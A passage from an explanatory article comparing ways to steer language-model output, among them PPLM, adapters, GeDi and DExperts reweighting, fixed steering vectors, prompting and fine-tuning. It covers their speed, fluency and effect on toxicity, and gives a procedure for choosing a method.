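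The adapters' responses were less varied, as the low Dist-1 score suggests. Madotto and colleagues read 200 of them and found the same few words repeated, such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" in negative responses. The responses could also sound abrupt when the conversation gave little opportunity to express the attribute.

On one Nvidia 1080 Ti, the adapter took 0.123 seconds per token and PPLM took 148.5. That PPLM time is far above the other measurements, so the roughly 1,200-fold difference is a poor guide to other set-ups. It is simpler to compare the number of texts needed with the about 880 steered responses used to train each adapter. Steering directly is less work for someone who needs only a few hundred texts.

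### What the alternatives need and change

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the wanted text | The input | Very little |
| Fine-tuning or adapters | Example texts, the weights and a training run | The weights, or small added modules | Little or none |
| Reweighting | Next-token probabilities and usually a guiding model | The output probabilities | 2 to 4 times ordinary generation with GPT-2 Large |
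| Fixed steering vector | Contrasting examples and access to hidden states | Hidden states, in a direction set in advance | Almost none |
| PPLM | A scorer, the weights and backward passes | The key-value history, differently for each token | 50 to 270 times ordinary generation with a classifier |

Reweighting is much faster than PPLM because it never runs the large model backward. It still has to score every possible next token, and an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of about 50,000. GeDi instead runs a smaller language model twice, once set to the wanted attribute and once to its opposite. Suppose "delightful" has a probability of 0.008 under the positive setting and 0.002 under the negative one. If both settings were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the word a 0.8 probability of belonging to positive text. If the smaller model was trained on film reviews,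 "cinematic" may be equally likely under both settings. It then scores 0.5, so the comparison doesn't steer every text toward films.

Reweighting can require little training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their guiding models in about three minutes on one GPU, using about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of nontoxic text. With these models, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. For sentiment, DExperts was trained on SST-5, the same film reviews that PPLM's classifier uses. PPLM therefore saves the work of collecting examples only when a word list is enough.

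Fixed vectors add even less overhead. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports about 61 milliseconds per token for unsteered Llama-3.3-70B on four H100 GPUs. Adding a precomputed honesty vector at one layer caused no measurable slowdown and added 0.3 gigabytes to the 142 gigabytes of memory already in use. The test generated one text at a time, so it doesn't show how a server handling many requests at once would perform.

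### A comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and fixed steering

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested most of these alternatives on newer models in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests).

The first task was to introduce a concept that the prompt did not ask for. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables, and five members of each, such as carrots. The researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept, using generic prompts such as "Describe a place." The second task was to avoid toxic replies to prompts designed to provoke them.

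For prompting, they put a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots" before the request. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) on 400 sentences about the concept. The three steering methods were all fixed before generation began:

- CAA adds the average difference between the hidden states of texts with and without the concept.
- ITI adds a direction taken from a linear classifier.
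- Linear AcT applies a linear map that moves hidden states toward those of the target texts.

A 32-billion-parameter language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. The researchers checked its ratings by scoring 1,200 continuations without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance, so the relevance ratings are less reliable.

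Steering could make base models write about the concept, but their text then became considerably less fluent and relevant. Much of this decline came from repetition. With Linear AcT and the concept "carrot", for example, SmolLM3 repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." CAA best balanced concept, fluency and relevance, and steering generally worked less well on larger models. Prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept than steering did.

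On instruction-tuned models, steering hardly raised concept scores above those of unsteered text. Fluency stayed high largely because the steering had so little effect. This matters because most chatbots run on instruction-tuned models.

The ranking reversed on the toxicity task, where all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did. They still had some effect on instruction-tuned models. Prompting may have been less effective because an instruction such as "Do not use negative words" competes with a user's prompt that pushes the other way, whereas a steering vector acts at every token. The small training set of 455 examples may also have limited fine-tuning.

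Macocco and colleagues then compared the fluency ratings with measures that are easier to compute, averaging the scores for each of 48 combinations of model and method. Perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency. The type-token ratio, which is essentially Dist-1 for whole words in a single text, had a correlation of 0.81.

As in earlier tests, repetition lowered perplexity. A continuation that only repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3. The type-token ratio did well because repetition was the main fault in this experiment, but it has the same weaknesses as Dist-1. These correlations are between averages, so they don't show how well the ratio would work on a single passage.

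None of these methods follows a gradient during generation, so the study provides no direct evidence about PPLM. Its warning about perplexity should still apply, since PPLM has the same problem with loops. The resistance of instruction-tuned models may carry over only in part. A fixed vector applies the same push whether or not it works, but PPLM can keep updating until its score rises. Those updates might overcome the resistance or become large enough to damage the text. Testing PPLM on the same eight models would show which happens.

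### Reweighting can collapse too

Leaving the hidden states alone does not prevent loops, because repeated words in the text are enough to sustain them. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Sami-ul Ahmed steered the logits of TinyLlama-1.1B with counts of one-, two- and three-token runs from a collection of text. For token i, the new logit is

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + λ · Σ wₙ log Pₙ(i | context), summed over n = 1, 2, 3

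Pₙ is the probability from runs of n tokens, wₙ is the weight for that run length, and λ is the steering strength. In one example with the *Don Quixote* counts, TinyLlama began repeating the same memories of rain, salt and sun at λ = 0.4. At 0.6, it repeated "You're welcome" in a film script. These two texts had perplexities of only 1.4 and 1.7.

Ahmed tested 13 strengths above zero with three collections. Only one of the 39 combinations, *Don Quixote* at λ = 0.1, brought the text closer to the target style, lowering the style model's perplexity on the output by 25 percent. A prompt to write in the style of Cervantes lowered it by 77 percent. On news headlines, where no λ helped, LoRA fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 93 percent.

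The formula may explain much of this failure. Ahmed's method changes only the logits of tokens that appear in its tables for the current context, and it never raises them, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If "thou" follows the last two words half the time in *Don Quixote*, the three-token term lowers its logit by 0.42 at λ = 1, while a word missing from the tables keeps its full logit. The method, as described, therefore favours words that the style does not use. This fits the results, in which the share of two-token runs that also occur in *Don Quixote* fell from 48 to 14 percent at high strength.

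The experiment shows that changing logits can produce loops and nonsense, but it is weak evidence against better designs such as DExperts. Any reweighting method still needs testing at several strengths.

### Choosing a method

The strongest rival to gradient steering is often plain sampling. Let q be the share of ordinary passages that have the wanted attribute, s the share of steered passages that have it, and r the number of ordinary passages that the model can generate in the time of one steered passage. If someone can reliably pick out the good ones, steering produces them faster only when

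s / q > r

In the PPLM paper's topic test, s was 46.9 percent and q was 11.1 percent, a ratio of about 4. By the earlier count of passes, r is about 8 for word lists, so ordinary sampling would have found on-topic passages faster. For sentiment, the ratio was about 2 and r is at least 50. Steering is therefore worthwhile mainly for attributes that are very rare in ordinary text.

The condition about picking out good passages matters. If 11.1 percent of ordinary passages are on topic, a set of ten includes at least one on-topic passage 69 percent of the time. But ranking them by the word-list score produced an on-topic passage only 15.8 percent of the time, so improving the ranking may help more than improving the generation.

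A user can choose a method in this order:

1. Check access. Without the weights, use a prompt, or reweighting if the interface returns probabilities.
2. Try a prompt, and have people read some of the results. If enough of them are good, stop there.
3. Generate a few hundred ordinary passages and a few dozen steered ones, count the successes, and compare s/q with r.
4. If the job needs the same attribute in thousands of texts, fine-tune on examples. If there are no examples, use gradient steering to write them, discard the bad ones and train an adapter.
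5. For smaller jobs, test a fixed vector and reweighting at several strengths.
6. Use gradient steering if it gives more good passages than these methods in the same computing time, and if the texts can wait.

Suppose a psychology lab wants passages that one group of readers would find suspenseful and another would find dull. It has a small classifier for each of 12 groups, trained on that group's ratings, but no one can describe in a prompt how the groups differ. The lab needs 60 passages of 50 tokens, two for each of 30 pairs of groups, and will read them all. In a pilot with GPT-2 XL, one passage in five succeeds with steering, compared with only about one in 5,000 without it.

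The ratio s/q is then 1,000, well above even the highest measured r, 270. At the speed Krause and colleagues measured, steering would take about 13 hours on one GPU, and ordinary sampling more than ten days. Fine-tuning would need a separate model for each pair. Fixed vectors are a strong alternative because the lab could subtract one group's vector from another's, so the pilot should include them. If they do worse, gradient steering is the right choice.

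Suppose a shop wants its chatbot, which runs on an instruction-tuned model, to sound friendlier. The chatbot writes 10,000 replies of 50 tokens a day. Even if the model were as small as GPT-2 XL, PPLM would take more than two and a half minutes per reply, compared with three seconds for ordinary generation. Producing a day's replies with PPLM would keep 18 GPUs running all day, whereas ordinary generation would need one GPU for about eight hours.

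The shop should start with a prompt, since friendliness is easy to describe and instruction-tuned models follow such requests well. If the tone still drifts, it can fine-tune the model on replies that its staff approved. If the replies are sometimes abusive, the toxicity results of Macocco and colleagues are a reason to test a fixed vector as well. That test should include harmless messages in several dialects to check for bias.
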